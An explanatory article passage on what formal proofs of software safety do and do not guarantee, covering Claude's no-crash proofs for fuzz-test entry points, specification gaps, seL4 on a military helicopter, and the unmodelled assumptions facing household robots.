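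EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the guarantees apply only to those test programs, which needn't reach every function in a library, and to a modelled RISC-V computer running Linux. The guarantees don't cover whether a library's output is correct, so an image library could return the wrong picture every time and still satisfy the no-crash requirement. The model also excludes physical faults, and Dalrymple and colleagues cite attacks on formally verified systems that exploited the physical properties of the hardware.

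*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) draws the same distinction in another case. Boris Cherny of Anthropic used a couple of short prompts to have Claude formalise a software toolkit, which led to 16 sets of bug fixes. Tolmach and Klaus consider this a very good way to find bugs, but not a way to establish whether the code is correct. They work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in the remaining human work, but OpenAI's mismatched theorems support their point.

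Verified software has also withstood sustained attacks on real machines, including a manned helicopter, in an American military research programme that Ammann cites. The verified components included the seL4 operating-system kernel. The proofs protected the helicopter against a class of failures that testing could easily have missed, though they didn't show that it would fly safely.

### What is left to check

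Moving the problem to the model is most useful when many proofs can share the same assumptions. Anthropic and Theorem's proofs concern compiled code, the instructions that the processor runs, so people don't have to trust the compiler. They still have to trust the model of the processor, but they can check it once and use it for all 239 test programs. Manufacturers also design processors to follow a published specification, and they can fix a chip that departs from it, whereas weather forecasters can only fix their model.

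A household robot has no such specification for the people, pets and furniture around it. Its developers could write down a thousand assumptions, prove that the robot is safe if all of them hold, and monitor most of them in use. They would still have to estimate how often something happens that the assumptions don't cover, which requires experience of real homes.
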